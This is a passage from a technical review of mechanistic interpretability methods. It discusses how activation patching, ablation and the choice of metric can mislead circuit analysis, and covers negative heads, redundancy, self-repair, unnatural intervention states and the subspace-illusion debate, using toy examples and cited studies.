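Zhang and Nanda met this problem with head 11.10 when they swapped the second mention of the repeated name. In the corrupted run, the original correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. Their threshold for detecting a negative head was two standard deviations below the average effect, or −0.027. They missed head 11.10 because its effect was −0.022, even though that was most of the way to the limit. They detected it easily when they measured the margin instead.

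After noise corruption, the correct name still had a probability of 0.13, and even probability detected both negative name movers. This happened because the corruption was weaker, and it does not make noise a better operator. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the original answer's probability fell to 0.0005. Probability then detected neither head, while the margin still detected both.

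In a noising experiment, removing a negative head can raise the probability of the correct answer only as far as 1. This limit should matter less for IOI in GPT-2 small, which gives the correct name an average probability of only 49% on clean prompts. In a small model that has mastered a synthetic task, the correct answer may start at 99.9%, so removing a negative head can raise its probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

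Using the log-probability solves the problem in only one patching direction. Restoring D in the example lowers it by 0.95, close to the margin's drop of 1. But patching the corrupted D into the clean run raises it by only 0.05, because the answer already has a probability of 0.92. Accuracy would miss D's effect in both directions, because neither patch changes which answer is ahead.

The margin suits signed effects because it has no upper or lower bound. However, it depends on the chosen wrong answer, and a negative effect does not show whether the head lowered the correct logit or raised the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several measures, since they take little compute once the model has run, and trust the margin most when the measures disagree.

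### Negative direct effects in a jet classifier

The signs in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* are harder to interpret. The model has about 1.3 million parameters and 16 particle-attention heads in four layers. It distinguishes jets (sprays of particles) that come from top quarks from jets that come from lighter quarks and gluons. The experiment corrupted each jet by substituting another jet's particles, then restored one head's clean output at a time. For the six heads in the proposed circuit, the results were:

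| Head | Role in the paper | Normalised effect | Normalised effect, second corruption | Change in average score for "top" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, head 1 | Primary source | +4.25 | +3.78 | −0.29 |
| Layer 0, head 2 | Secondary source | −1.92 | −1.72 | +0.13 |
| Layer 1, head 0 | Relay | −1.13 | −0.67 | +0.08 |
| Layer 1, head 1 | Relay | −2.95 | −2.51 | +0.20 |
| Layer 1, head 3 | Relay | −2.48 | −2.17 | +0.17 |
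| Layer 3, head 3 | Readout | +0.71 | +0.66 | −0.05 |

The last column follows from the paper's averages for the first corruption. The score, log P(top) − log P(not top), averaged 0.021 in the clean run and 0.089 in the corrupted run. The denominator of the normalised effect is therefore −0.068, and dividing by it reverses every sign. Restoring the "primary source" actually lowered the score, making "top" less likely relative to "not top".

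This would be informative if the score were a margin for the correct answer, but a higher score always means "top", whatever the correct answer is. The clean average of 0.021 also implies a mixture of both kinds of jet, since near the end of the network top jets score about +3.7 on average and the others about −2.5. A head that raised the score for top jets and lowered it equally for the others would show no effect, just as averaging the score for "+" over both values of s hides the effects of A and D. The gap of 0.068 is about 1% of the distance between the two classes, so the normalised effects compare one small average shift with another.

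The second corruption, which moved whole jets to other places in the batch, tested whether the signs depend on how the input is corrupted. All six signs stayed the same, so the pattern is stable. But the second experiment used the same score and again had a negative denominator, so it cannot show that a positive effect means support for the right answer. The effects were smaller under this corruption even though the denominator was also smaller, so the shifts in the score must have shrunk by a larger proportion than the denominator did. The paper attributes the smaller effects to the smaller denominator, which on its own would have made them larger. Gaussian noise pushed the model's output strongly towards "not top", which reversed the sign of the denominator, and the paper leaves those results out of the comparison.

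Other experiments in the paper can be used to test the roles. Zero-ablation used only top jets, for which the score is a true margin. Removing any of the six heads lowered the score by about 0.5 to 1.5, so none of them worked against the correct answer there. This result alone doesn't settle their roles, because a head that adds a constant push towards "top" would give the same result, as head C does when the answer is "+".

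A constant push cannot explain the results for AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen top jet scores higher than a randomly chosen jet of the other kind. Adding the same amount to every jet's score leaves AUC unchanged. The experimenters switched off all 16 heads, then switched on the six circuit heads one by one. The two heads with positive effects came first and brought AUC to 0.892. Adding the four "negative" heads in turn raised it to 0.905, 0.909, 0.947 and 0.953. The largest of these four gains came from layer 1, head 3, which had the second most negative direct effect.

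The paper argues that a relay's clean output is useful only together with a clean signal from the source, so inserting it alone into a corrupted run does damage. This explanation could hold for the three heads in layer 1, but not for the −1.92 at layer 0, head 2, which has no earlier heads to depend on. The paper calls this head a secondary source mainly because its average output points in nearly the same direction as the primary source's (cosine similarity 0.92). Two heads could have such similar average outputs because they share a constant component, even if they respond differently to individual jets.

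The paper also describes heads within a layer as partly redundant, because zeroing two of them together did less damage than their separate effects would suggest. But zeroing both layer 0 heads lowered the margin by 0.73, the same as zeroing head 2 alone, while zeroing head 1 alone lowered it by about 1.51. The joint effect matches that of a single head for all four pairs of circuit heads within a layer, but for none of the pairs across layers. The code probably zeroed only one of the two heads in each within-layer pair, in which case the figures are not evidence for or against redundancy.

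There is firmer evidence that the six heads matter as a group, since together they keep 97.3% of the full model's AUC. The signs do not show which heads are sources and which are relays. A better test would compute the direct effects separately for the two kinds of jet, using the correct answer to set the direction of the margin.

### Signed recoveries in TabPFN

In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) ran into a similar cancellation and discarded the affected results. TabPFN-2.5 is a transformer that reads a table of labelled examples and predicts the label of a new row. They studied an 18-layer version that predicts a number, and patched the three heads in each layer that combine information across the columns.

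In one task each row contained 50 numbers, and the label was the square of their sum. When Gupta and colleagues replaced 25 of the numbers with random ones, some predictions rose and others fell, leaving an average gap of only about −0.05 between the clean and corrupted runs. Some heads then appeared to recover a large percentage of this gap, but these peaks changed with the random seed. They therefore added 3 to ten of the numbers instead, which moved the predictions mostly in one direction and gave a gap of −1.81. The largest recoveries were:

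| Head | Layer | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Head 0 | 5 | +13.2% |
| Head 1 | 17 | −25.5% |
| Head 2 | 13 | −18.5% |

A positive recovery means that the patch moved the average prediction towards the clean prediction, whether or not the clean prediction was accurate, and a negative recovery means that the patch moved it further away. There is no competing wrong answer here, so the sign doesn't mean what it does for a margin effect. Head 1 has the largest effect by absolute size, but only head 0 moved the prediction closer to its clean value.

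Gupta and colleagues interpret the negative recoveries as interference. They suggest that by layers 13 and 17 the two runs have diverged so far that a clean activation disrupts the corrupted computation instead of repairing it. But a head can have a negative recovery without any disruption. In the four-head example, restoring head D recovers −20% of the gap because D responds to the bit in the opposite direction from the other heads. Heads 1 and 2 might similarly offset part of a change that other components make.

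Patching in the other direction could help distinguish the two explanations. If a head offsets the others by a fixed amount, inserting its corrupted output into the clean run should also have a negative effect of the same size. If the clean activation causes damage because it does not fit the corrupted run, there is no reason to expect the effects to match. In Gupta and colleagues' ablations, head 1 has its largest effect at layer 17, where its recovery is also most negative. This makes it more likely that the head does something important at that layer, but that would be consistent with both explanations.

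A change of sign can also distort a percentage, as it does in Gupta and colleagues' other task, where the label is a·b + c. Ablating the part of the attention output that belongs to the label changed the average prediction from 4.117 to −0.32, a change of 108% of the original prediction. They warn against reading this as a stronger effect than a complete loss of the prediction, since the figure exceeds 100% only because the prediction crossed zero.

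## Why can a component look essential under one operator and dispensable under another?

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing or corrupting its output breaks the behaviour. It is sufficient if inserting its output into a run that lacks the behaviour restores it, or if the insertion redirects the model to another input's answer. These are different tests, so a component can pass one and fail the other.

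### Two heads in an AND, an OR and a sum

Suppose heads A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. A later component combines the two outputs, and the model gives the clean answer if the result is 1. In the last row, the margin instead grows in proportion to the sum of the outputs.

| Arrangement | Corrupt A in the clean run | Corrupt both | Restore A in the corrupted run | Restore both |
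|---|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | Answer lost | Answer lost | No change | Answer restored |
| A OR B | No change | Answer lost | Answer restored | Answer restored |
| A + B | Half the effect | Full effect | Half the effect | Full effect |

Noising one head at a time finds the heads of the AND, and denoising one head at a time finds those of the OR, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's toy circuit. Either method finds the heads of the sum.

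These labels depend on which prompt the researcher calls clean. If the researcher swaps the two prompts in the OR arrangement, the clean outputs are 0. Inserting a 1 from either head then changes the answer, so noising finds both heads. In a bit-flip pair, both prompts are ordinary inputs with their own correct answers, so a researcher can run noising in both directions and compare the results.

The arrangement also affects automated searches for circuits, the sub-networks that account for a behaviour. Chen, Yang and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) that most such searches use noising. A greedy search tests one connection at a time and deletes it if the output barely changes. In an OR arrangement, if the search tests A's connection first, it deletes it, and B's then looks essential because it is the only one left. If the search starts with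 B, it keeps A's instead. Methods that estimate every connection's effect from gradients in the intact model find neither connection.

Chen and colleagues propose searching for connections once by noising and once by denoising. Connections found only by noising belong to AND arrangements, those found only by denoising belong to OR arrangements, and those found by both belong to sums. The two searches need comparable thresholds. Otherwise, a connection in a sum can pass one threshold, fail the other, and be misclassified as AND or OR. In the language models they examined, OR arrangements typically joined backup paths for the same function, while AND arrangements often joined paths with different functions.

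Under denoising, a late component can also be sufficient simply because the information has to pass through it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the corrupted prompts consist of random words, noising finds the head, the neuron and both word embeddings, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. The neuron's stored value comes from a clean run, so it already includes the contributions of the head and both embeddings.

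### Two heads and a clipped output

Redundancy can also make operators disagree when they all work in the same direction, from a clean run. Let two heads each add 2s to a total, where s is +1 or −1, and let the model clip the total to between −1 and 1. Treat the clipped output as the margin. When s is +1, the results are:

| Intervention | Total | Output after clipping | Signed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
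| None | 4 | 1 | – |
| Zero one head | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Flip one head | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Zero both heads | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Flip both heads | −4 | −1 | 2 |

Each head looks dispensable under zero-ablation, although zeroing both removes the whole margin. Flipping one head has the same effect as zeroing both because the flipped head cancels the other. Mean ablation gives the same results as zero-ablation if the two values of s are equally common, since each head's average output is then 0. Resampling one head has an average effect of 0.5 because half the draws repeat the original value.

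Flipping can fail to expose redundancy. With a third head of the same kind, the total is 6, and flipping one head leaves 2. The model still clips this to 1, so the effect is 0. A researcher would have to flip two heads together to see any change.

Transformers do not usually clip their logits, but accuracy, or a probability close to 1, can similarly hide changes in the margin.

Philosophers call an effect overdetermined when it has several causes and each would have been enough. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has this problem because of the definition of a cause it adopted. Patching experiments rely on David Lewis's counterfactual theory, in which an effect depends on a cause if the effect would not have happened without that cause. When two heads are each enough to produce an answer, the answer depends on neither head by this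 test. Intervening on one head at a time will miss both on every prompt, so collecting more data will not help.

Intervening on several components together can find such causes, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. A one-layer model with four heads has only 15 non-empty sets of heads, so a researcher can test them all.

### Patching moves a contrast, ablation removes a level

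Patching and ablation can disagree without any clipping. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, proves this for an idealised model in which components add their outputs together and a linear function reads the sum:

F(x) = F₀(x) + α₁(x)v₁ + … + αₖ(x)vₖ

score(x) = ψ(F(x)) + b

Each of the k components writes along a fixed direction vᵢ with a strength αᵢ(x) that depends on the input x. F₀ is everything else in the model, ψ is the linear function and b is a constant. The sign of the score determines the answer. Let βᵢ = ψ(vᵢ), the change in the score when component i's strength rises by 1.

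Now take two inputs, a donor x_A with a positive score and a receiver x_B with a negative one. The theorem gives the change in the receiver's score under each intervention:

patching component i from the donor: βᵢ × (αᵢ(x_A) − αᵢ(x_B))

ablating component i: −βᵢ × αᵢ(x_B)

Substituting the new strength into the score shows that the effect of patching depends on the difference between the component's strengths on the two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on its strength on the receiver. If a component has the same large strength on both inputs, ablating it can change the answer, but patching it does nothing. Only patching has an effect when the component is inactive on the receiver and active on the donor.

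Khemais also constructs a case in which patching any one component is sufficient to change the answer, but no single component is necessary for keeping it, because the answer stays the same when any one is ablated. Suppose there are two components, both with a β of 1, and each has a strength of −0.5 on the receiver and 1 on the donor. Nothing else contributes, so the receiver's score is −1 and the donor's is 2. Patching either component raises the receiver's score to 0.5, which changes the answer. Ablating either one raises the score only to −0.5, which leaves the answer unchanged.

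Khemais attributes this result to redundancy, but a single component can also produce it. If that component has the same strengths and b is −0.5, the receiver's score is again −1 and the donor's is 0.5. Patching the component gives 0.5 and ablating it gives −0.5, as before. The constant b already favours the receiver's answer, so the model gives that answer even without the component. A strong patching effect with a weak ablation effect is therefore not enough to show that a network has redundant components.

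Khemais tested the prediction on transformers with four layers of four heads. Each prompt listed three keys with their values, followed by a marker and one more token. One marker meant that this token was the key to look up. The other meant that the token was the key encoded with a fixed code, so the model had to decode it before looking up the value. Both kinds of prompt could have the same correct answer, so a researcher could pair them.

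In one trained model, patching the output of the first layer's MLP between paired prompts changed the answer 85% of the time. Ablating the MLP by removing selected directions from its output weights left 57% of the receiver's answers correct. For a single component, this is equivalent to removing those directions from its output. In almost all the errors, the model looked up the displayed token as if it were the key, so the ablation had removed the decoding step and left the lookup intact. The two tests clearly differ, but the MLP is hardly dispensable if 43% of answers are wrong without those directions. The search had also found no other component that was sufficient by itself, so redundancy is not the obvious explanation for the difference.

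The theorem assumes that ablating one component leaves all the others unchanged, which is often false. An MLP receives the output of the heads in its own layer, so ablating a head changes the MLP's output. Khemais measured the error this introduces for 39 combinations of ablated components in five models. The idealised model predicted the ablated network's answers less often when the error was larger (rank correlation −0.83). An error cut-off that seemed to separate good predictions from bad ones in the first 14 combinations failed on the other 25.

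The theorem also assumes a linear readout. This assumption holds exactly in these small models, which have no normalisation before the unembedding, but not in GPT-2 small, which normalises there.

In one of the five models, a first-layer head seems essential for plain keys when it is ablated alone, but dispensable for them when its layer's MLP is ablated as well. Ablating only the head made the model decode tokens that were already plain keys on 93% of plain-key prompts, though it still answered 96% of coded prompts correctly. With both the head and the MLP ablated, the model answered 99.7% of plain-key prompts correctly but read 97.7% of the coded tokens literally.

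### Self-repair

Other components can also compensate for an ablation. Wang and colleagues studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small in 2022 and found that other heads began copying the correct name after they removed the name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues named the compensation between layers in their 7-billion-parameter model the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite that work as finding that other components restore about 0.7 of the lost effect, so ablating a component that adds 1 to a logit would lower the logit by only about 0.3. The component would then look less important than one that adds 0.4 and has no backup.

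Normalisation causes some of this repair, because removing one output rescales the rest of the residual stream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* credits Rushing and Nanda (2024) with documenting this.

In self-repair, a backup head changes its output when another head is ablated, unlike the redundant second head in the clipping example, whose output is the same whether or not the first head is present. When *Conditional Co-Ablation* ablated the three name movers, the direct contribution of eight known backup heads to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. The margin fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, so by that measure the name movers hardly matter. But ablating them together with the backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

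A search that ablates heads one at a time in the intact model will underestimate both groups. It underestimates the name movers because the backups compensate for their loss, and it underestimates the backups because they have little to do while the name movers are working. *Conditional Co-Ablation* proves that measurements of individual components in the intact model cannot always distinguish a completely dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Its method for finding backups therefore compares two states of the model:

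1. Choose a set of primary components, here the three name movers.
2. Ablate one candidate head in the intact model and record how the logits change.
3. Ablate the primary set and use the resulting logits as a new baseline. Ablate the candidate as well and record how the logits change from this baseline.
4. Subtract the size of the first change from the size of the second. The result is the candidate's score.
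5. Repeat for every other head and rank the heads by score.

The size of a change in the logits is its variance across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A shift that affects all logits equally therefore has size zero. The calculation does not require the correct answer.

In the clipping example, with the margin as the measure, zeroing the second head has an effect of 0 while the first is present and 1 after the first is removed, so the second head scores 1. An irrelevant head scores 0 because zeroing it has no effect in either state. A head that is equally important in both states also scores 0, which keeps generally important heads from outranking the backups.

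For the IOI task, a known backup head scored higher than a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. This figure was 67% for the best score taken from the intact model alone and 77% for the best score taken only after removing the name movers. These percentages also depend on the replacement value used for ablation.

Two controls support the result. The first used other sets of three heads whose removal changed the output by about as much as removing the name movers. When these were the primary set, the method ranked backups above other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance, so the ranking depends on which heads are removed. The second control kept the normalisation divisors at their original values. The figure rose from 94% to 98%, so rescaling by normalisation does not explain the result.

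A head can score highly without repairing anything, as in the clipping example, where the heads' outputs do not change. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tested for repair by ablating the name movers while holding the eight highest-scoring heads at their outputs from the intact model. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely. In the clipping example, the same test would change nothing. Without the response of those eight heads, removing the name movers would have lowered the margin by about 1.18 (0.28 + 0.90), roughly four times the 0.28 measured when the heads could respond.

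The evidence is weaker outside this well-studied circuit. In 12 further tests on four types of head, the score agreed in direction with measured repair 11 times, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Researchers must also choose the primary components before using the method, and self-repair can make those hard to identify.

### When a chain of causes has no overall effect

Mueller describes a second way in which counterfactual tests miss causes, using an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived without it. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive. Self-repair has a similar structure. Ablating a name mover causes a backup head to respond, and this response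 preserves the answer that the ablation would otherwise have damaged.

An early component can therefore shape an important later component but have almost no effect on the output when patched. Mueller gives an example from Pythia-70M, a 70-million-parameter language model. Earlier work had used features, which are directions in the model's activations that respond to recognisable patterns, to trace how the model continues a numbered list. One of these features promoted the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit explained how the model computed it.

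Mueller repeated the search, this time measuring effects on that feature's activation instead of on a difference between logits. The new search found a chain of earlier features that detected particular numbers, then sequences of numbers, then increasing sequences. It also found features for citations containing numbers, which may reflect the text in the sample more than how the model counts. Including every component that affects an intermediate step would make the circuit too large to understand, so Mueller recommends using more varied data and testing on inputs that the search did not use.

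### Scoring removal and replacement together

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* combines ablation and patching in one search. Its prompts to Pythia-410M contain 200 symbols, each a B or a C, followed by 50 copies of A. The measured output is the logit of "various" minus the logit of "successful", and neither word is a correct continuation of the prompt. The count effect is the change in this difference when the number of Bs rises from 50 to 150.

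The search looks for small groups of heads that score well on two tests at the final position of the prompt:

removal = 1 − |count effect after zeroing the heads| ÷ |count effect|

recovery = 1 − |count effect − shift caused by patching| ÷ |count effect|

The recovery score measures the effect of replacing the heads' outputs with their average outputs from prompts with the opposite count, averaged over both directions. A score of 1 means that zeroing removes the whole count effect or, for recovery, that patching reproduces it exactly.

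| Order of the symbols | Heads selected | Removal | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Bs first | 1 | 0.906 | 0.974 |
| All Cs first | 12 | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Alternating | 3 | 0.916 | 0.914 |
| Random | about 7 | 0.866 | 0.823 |

Random groups of the same size from the same layers scored below 0.1 on removal. They also scored below 0.1 on recovery, which was reported for them in only one direction.

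The two tests agree much better here than in Khemais's experiment, partly because the study zeroes the heads under both counts and then takes the difference. With a linear readout, any constant in the heads' outputs cancels, so both tests measure the same contrast and should give the same score. A gap between the scores is a sign of nonlinearity. In the clipping example, zeroing one head leaves the outputs for the two values of s at 1 and −1, so removal is 0, while patching one head covers half the distance between them, so recovery is 0.5. For prompts that put all the Cs first, the scores differ in the same direction but by much less, and redundancy is only one possible reason.

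The agreement also arises partly because the search selected heads that did well on both tests. For randomly ordered symbols, a baseline that selected the same number of heads by sensitivity alone scored 0.895 on removal and 0.716 on recovery. In further tests, adding a head to a group lowered the combined score in between 17% and 31% of cases. A head's value therefore depends on which others are already in the group, as it does in the AND and OR arrangements.

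### Necessary and readable, but not transferable

Patching between two similar prompts is a limited test of sufficiency. If a head holds the instruction "add", its activation should also make the model add when a researcher inserts it into a prompt that asks for subtraction. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, tested this in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and separated four kinds of evidence about a head:

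- Necessity: zeroing the head damages the behaviour.
- Decodability: a linear classifier can read information about the task from the head's activation.
- Reversibility: after zeroing, restoring the head's own activation on the same prompt repairs the damage.
- Transfer: the head's activation from another prompt makes the model perform that prompt's computation.

The clearest case involved questions about adding and subtracting times in Qwen2.5-7B. Zeroing five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of question. Restoring the most important head's activation across the prompt repaired 82% of the damage from zeroing it. Quirke then copied this head's activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, which by itself looks like a successful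 transfer.

A control ruled out that reading. When the activation came from another prompt with the same operation as the receiver, the corresponding rise was 1.338. The head seems to carry something general about the prompt, with no visible difference between operations. The heads tested in the other two models also failed to transfer a computation. Inserting their activations had a similarly broad effect, had almost no effect, or lowered the log-probability of the answer it should have raised, in one case by 0.21. In Llama-3-8B, restoring one head repaired all the damage on questions about the properties of digits, but inserting its activation from a different computation changed the log-probability by only 0.001.

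This last result is the reverse of the construction in which patching has an effect and ablation does not. We would expect it if later layers depend on the head's output being at a certain level, but that level hardly varies between the computations. An AND arrangement could also explain it, if other components have to change at the same time. Decoding the difference from the head's output with a classifier does not settle the matter, because the model may not use that difference. A successful transfer would also have needed careful interpretation, since patches can act through dormant pathways that the model does not normally use.

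Quirke's negative results cover only attention heads, in about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type. To check that the method could detect a transferable state, Quirke inserted a known task direction into prompts that left the task unspecified. This raised Qwen's success rate from 27% to 80%. The same direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else, so the check does not cover the situation in the main experiments.

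A second check used three two-layer transformers, each with four heads per layer, that Quirke trained on addition and subtraction modulo 10. All three learned the task perfectly, but only one stored the operation in a compact state at the position of the instruction. In that model, inserting the direction for the other operation raised the rate of switched answers from 4% to 94%. With random directions of the same length, the rate was at most 33%. The other two models had no strong state of this kind for the test to detect.

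## How far do artificial interventions stand in for natural ones?

A patch can act through a pathway that the model does not use on ordinary inputs. In that case, if the patched model gives the expected answer, that is poor evidence of how the model normally computes it.

A natural intervention changes a component by changing the input. Replacing a 1 with a 0 in the prompt changes every component that reads the bit and everything that depends on those components. A patch changes one component directly and leaves the others as they were. We can judge how well it imitates a natural intervention by three standards:

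- Natural value: the component produces the inserted value on some input.
- Natural state: the whole internal state just after the patch, including the outputs of all the other components, occurs on some input.
- Matching effect: the change in the output predicts what a change of input would do through that component.

Zero usually fails the natural-value standard. A bit-flip patch always meets it but can still create a state that no input produces.

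The vocabulary of causal mediation analysis can hide this gap. *Localizing Model Behavior With Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod et al., 2023) explains that replacing a component's output with its value on another input measures the "natural indirect effect" through that component. Only the inserted value is natural, though. Everything that does not depend on the component keeps its original value, so the resulting combination of activations may never occur in a normal run.

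### Two heads that always agree

Suppose two heads both report the same bit s, so that their outputs a₁ and a₂ are both +1 or both −1 on every input. A later neuron computes

u = ReLU(a₁ − a₂ − 1)

On natural inputs a₁ − a₂ is 0, so the ReLU receives −1 and the neuron is silent. Let the model's score, logit("+") − logit("−"), be a₁ + a₂ − 4u. When s is +1, the interventions give:

| Intervention | a₁ | a₂ | Neuron u | Margin | Signed effect |
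|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | – |
| Zero head 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flip head 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −4 | 6 |
| Flip head 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flip the bit in the input | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 4 |

Zeroing head 2 inserts a value that the head never produces, but the neuron stays inactive and the effect of 1 equals the head's contribution. Flipping head 2 inserts a value that the head produces on half of all inputs, and this activates the neuron. The resulting effect of 6 is larger than that of changing the bit in the input, and only 2 of the 6 come from the head's ordinary contribution.

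When s is −1, flipping head 1 activates the neuron instead, and the margin rises from 2 to 4. Averaged over the two inputs, the effect of flipping is 0 for head 1 and 4 for head 2. A researcher would conclude from these averages that only head 2 contributes to the margin, although the heads contribute equally on every natural input. Zeroing either head has an effect of 1 on each input.

That success depends on the neuron's threshold. If the threshold were 0.5 instead of 1, zeroing head 2 would activate the neuron too. An unnatural state doesn't always distort the result, however. Flipping head 1 when s is +1 creates a combination that never occurs naturally, but the neuron stays inactive and the effect of 2 is correct.

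### Why patches leave the natural states

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that patching single coordinates of an activation vector avoids new combinations only if the set of natural vectors is a Cartesian product, meaning every value of one coordinate occurs with every combination of values of the others. The argument also works if each head's output counts as one coordinate. The two heads above fail the condition because only (1, 1) and (−1, −1) occur, while the product would also contain (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

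The same problem arises with continuous values. If the natural states fill a circle of radius r centred on the origin, they include (r, 0) and (0, r). Combining the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41r from its centre.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

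- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between the average activations in two conditions.
- A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned directions and returns an imperfect reconstruction.
- Boundless DAS is a version of distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction or subspace that carries a chosen variable. A patch then replaces only that part of the activation.

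The main measure was the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the edited vectors would have to move to match the distribution of natural ones. For all three methods, this distance was larger than the baseline between two sets of natural vectors. The experiment shows that divergence is common for these methods. None of them replaces a whole head's output, however, so the experiment does not measure how often doing that causes divergence.

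### Harmless and harmful divergence

Some divergence cannot affect the output. If a later matrix W multiplies the activation h, and the edit adds a vector v with Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh. Such vectors form the null space of W. A nonlinear computation can also give the same result after a change, for instance when it uses only the sign of a number and the edit alters only its size. Grant and colleagues regard these cases as harmless to claims about the computation as a whole, though not necessarily to claims about its internal steps.

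They call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, meaning one that is inactive on natural inputs. Their example is a small network with three ReLU units whose outputs add up to a score, where a positive score means class A. They took two inputs from each class, then added the difference between the class averages to the class B activations.

| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
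|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A, first input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Class A, second input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Class B, either input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Class B, first input, edited | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Class B, second input, edited | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The edit changes both class B answers to A. For the first input it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates, while for the second it works through unit 1, which class A does use. An average over inputs would count both as successes.

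Grant and colleagues note that the answer no longer changes if they first project the edited activation onto the region between natural class A activations, and they take this as confirmation that divergence caused the change. But the nearest point in that region is the average of the two class A activations, which the network scores 0, the same as class B. The projection therefore removes both changes of answer, including the one that did not involve the hidden unit.

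A hidden pathway can also affect behavior in ways that the experiment does not reveal. In an extended version of the network, the edit activates the third unit, which makes the model predict a third class when a separate context value exceeds 0.75. Without the edit, the context value must exceed 1.25. An experiment that used only low context values would miss this change.

The proposed remedy adds a penalty to the training of a DAS direction. It penalises each patched activation's distance from the average of natural activations that have the variable values the patched activation should have. In the 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence without reducing the share of patches that gave the intended answer. In a synthetic task with ten classes, the earth mover's distance was 0.007 after training on this penalty alone, compared with 0.032 after training on behaviour alone.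 The directions trained on the penalty also transferred better to classes not seen in training.

This method reduces both harmless and harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues leave open how to tell the two apart. It also needs a direction to train, so it doesn't apply when a researcher swaps a head's complete output.

### The subspace illusion

The best-known dispute about unnatural states concerns patches to part of a component. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that replacing an activation's value along one direction, while leaving the rest unchanged, can appear to find a variable where the model does not use it.

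Their argument has a simple toy version. A linear network copies its input x through three hidden units, whose values are (x, 0, x). The output weights are 0, 2 and 1, so only the third unit carries x to the output. The first unit contains x but has no influence, and the second has influence but is always 0. Now patch from the input −1 into the input 1:

| Patched direction | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
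|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 alone | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Units 1 and 2 in equal parts | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last patch gives the intended output without changing the unit that normally carries x. The two inputs differ along this direction because of unit 1, and the patch converts that difference into a change in unit 2. Replacing units 1 and 2 separately, or both together, would not change the output. The problem arises only when a single direction mixes an inactive unit with an irrelevant one.

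In GPT-2 small, they searched for a direction that encodes whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt comes first or second. They found one in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP, which is not part of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed. Patching that direction lowered the margin by about 1.3, while patching all the neurons in the layer raised it by about 0.4. Roughly half of the direction lay in the null space of the MLP's output matrix. Removing that half made the effect about 3.3 times smaller.

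They also found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights at the same location in the network. Such a layer cannot have learned to compute name positions, so its location and the search for a direction were enough to produce the effect.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They argue that these patches reveal facts about distributed representations, and that evidence of a real dormant pathway would be a discovery about the network's latent causal structure. They also make three more specific objections.

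The test for an illusion compares the patch with a version that omits the null-space part, and counts a large fall in the effect as an illusion. Wu and colleagues apply it to unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees is the correct direction. Omitting its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has only 20% of the original effect, so the test wrongly classifies the correct direction as an illusion.

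That figure depends on whether the researcher rescales the shortened direction to length 1. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the gap larger, but in this network it removes the gap. Patching along the rescaled direction changes the hidden units from (x, 0, x) to (x, 0.4d, x + 0.2d), where d is the difference between the two inputs. The output is then 0.8d + x + 0.2d = x + d, which is the full effect. The rescaled test also accepts the misleading mixture of units 1 and 2, because with a single output both directions reduce to the same one, so this toy network cannot show whether the test works.

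The next objection is about effect size. Patching the MLP directions gave the intended answer in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with 70% when Wu and colleagues patched a direction in the residual stream at layer 8. They interpret the low figure as a failure to find any relevant structure. But measured by the margin, the direction that changed 4.2% of answers closed 46.7% of the gap, so a researcher who ranks components by their effect on the margin would still notice it.

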